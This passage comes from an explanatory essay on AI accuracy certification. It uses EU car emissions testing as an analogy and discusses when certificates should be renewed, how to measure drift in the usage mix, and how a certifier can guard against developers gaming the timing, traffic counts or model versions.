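The car and its laboratory results are the same in every row, but its official emissions roughly quadruple. The EU could make this correction without retesting the car because the test had measured the two kinds of driving separately.

The EU applied each step to newly approved models first and to all new cars a year later. During 2025, two nearly identical new hybrids could therefore have official emissions of 24 and 69 grams because the manufacturer had obtained approval for one of them earlier. A certifier should switch every model to a new mix on the same day, or at least publish both rates until every model has switched.

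Announcing the steps years ahead gave manufacturers time to adapt, but also to object. Carmakers' associations have lobbied against the 2027 step, which makes it harder for their members to meet the EU's emission targets. Developers would have a similar reason to defend an outdated mix if their models scored better under it. A certifier can limit the lobbying by deciding in advance which records it will use to calculate the new shares, and then adopting the result.

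### When to renew

A certifier can renew on a fixed date or in response to an event. Each trigger gives someone an opportunity to manipulate the result.

| Trigger | What it catches | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Slow changes that nobody reported | A developer that delays a weak product until the sample is complete |
| Measured drift in the mix | Rapid growth of a segment | A developer that supplies the counts or defines the segments |
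| A new product | Use with no graded answers | A developer that calls a product a feature or a preview |
| A new model | Changes in accuracy | A developer that updates a model without renaming it, or submits many versions |

A yearly renewal is easy to plan and enforce, but the developer knows when it is coming. If the certifier always sampled in August, the sample would contain few students, and a developer could promote a unit converter that month to add easy questions. Sampling on randomly chosen days throughout the year greatly reduces both problems.

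One way to measure drift is the share of use that has moved between segments, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. In the example, this is (15 + 5 + 20 + 0) ÷ 2 = 20 percentage points. The overall rate can't change by more than this share multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest segment rates, here 20% × 7 points = 1.4 points. The actual change is 1.05 points. The change in the overall rate is a better trigger for re-baselining than the share moved, because movement between segments with similar rates barely affects it. A threshold of half a point would be reasonable, since that is about the margin of error for a sample of 5,000.

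The developer usually supplies the traffic counts, so it could report favourable shifts sooner than unfavourable ones. The certifier should collect the counts every month and check them against billing records. Public data are only a partial check, since OpenAI, for example, says that its regularly updated data on individual ChatGPT accounts probably underrepresent business and technical use. A rival could also try to force a renewal by flooding the API with requests, but this would be expensive. Raising the API's share from 20% to 25% would take extra requests equal to almost 7% of the developer's total traffic.

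The definition of a new product shouldn't depend on what the developer calls it. The certifier could count any new surface, tool or type of output as a product once it accounts for 1% of answers, even if the developer labels it a preview. The certificate should list the product as not covered until the certifier has graded it.

A change of model is the most obvious reason to renew a certificate, but the model's name is a poor way to detect one, because a developer can replace the weights, the hidden instructions or the search tool and keep the same name. The certifier should require notice of all these changes and send a fixed set of questions every week to catch any that the developer fails to report. A developer could also submit one minor version after another until one passes by luck. If a model with a rate at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, five versions have a 23% chance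 of getting at least one certificate. Publishing every failed attempt would discourage this, and the certifier could also require stronger evidence from a developer that has just failed.

For a large model, a sensible rule would be to renew within a year, or sooner if the model changes, a new product passes 1% of answers, or the reweighted rate moves by half a point. The standard mix can last longer, perhaps three years, because it is used for comparison. Small operators with a narrow product and a stable group of customers could reasonably go two years between full samples, provided they report changes to the model, documents or search tool as soon as they make them.
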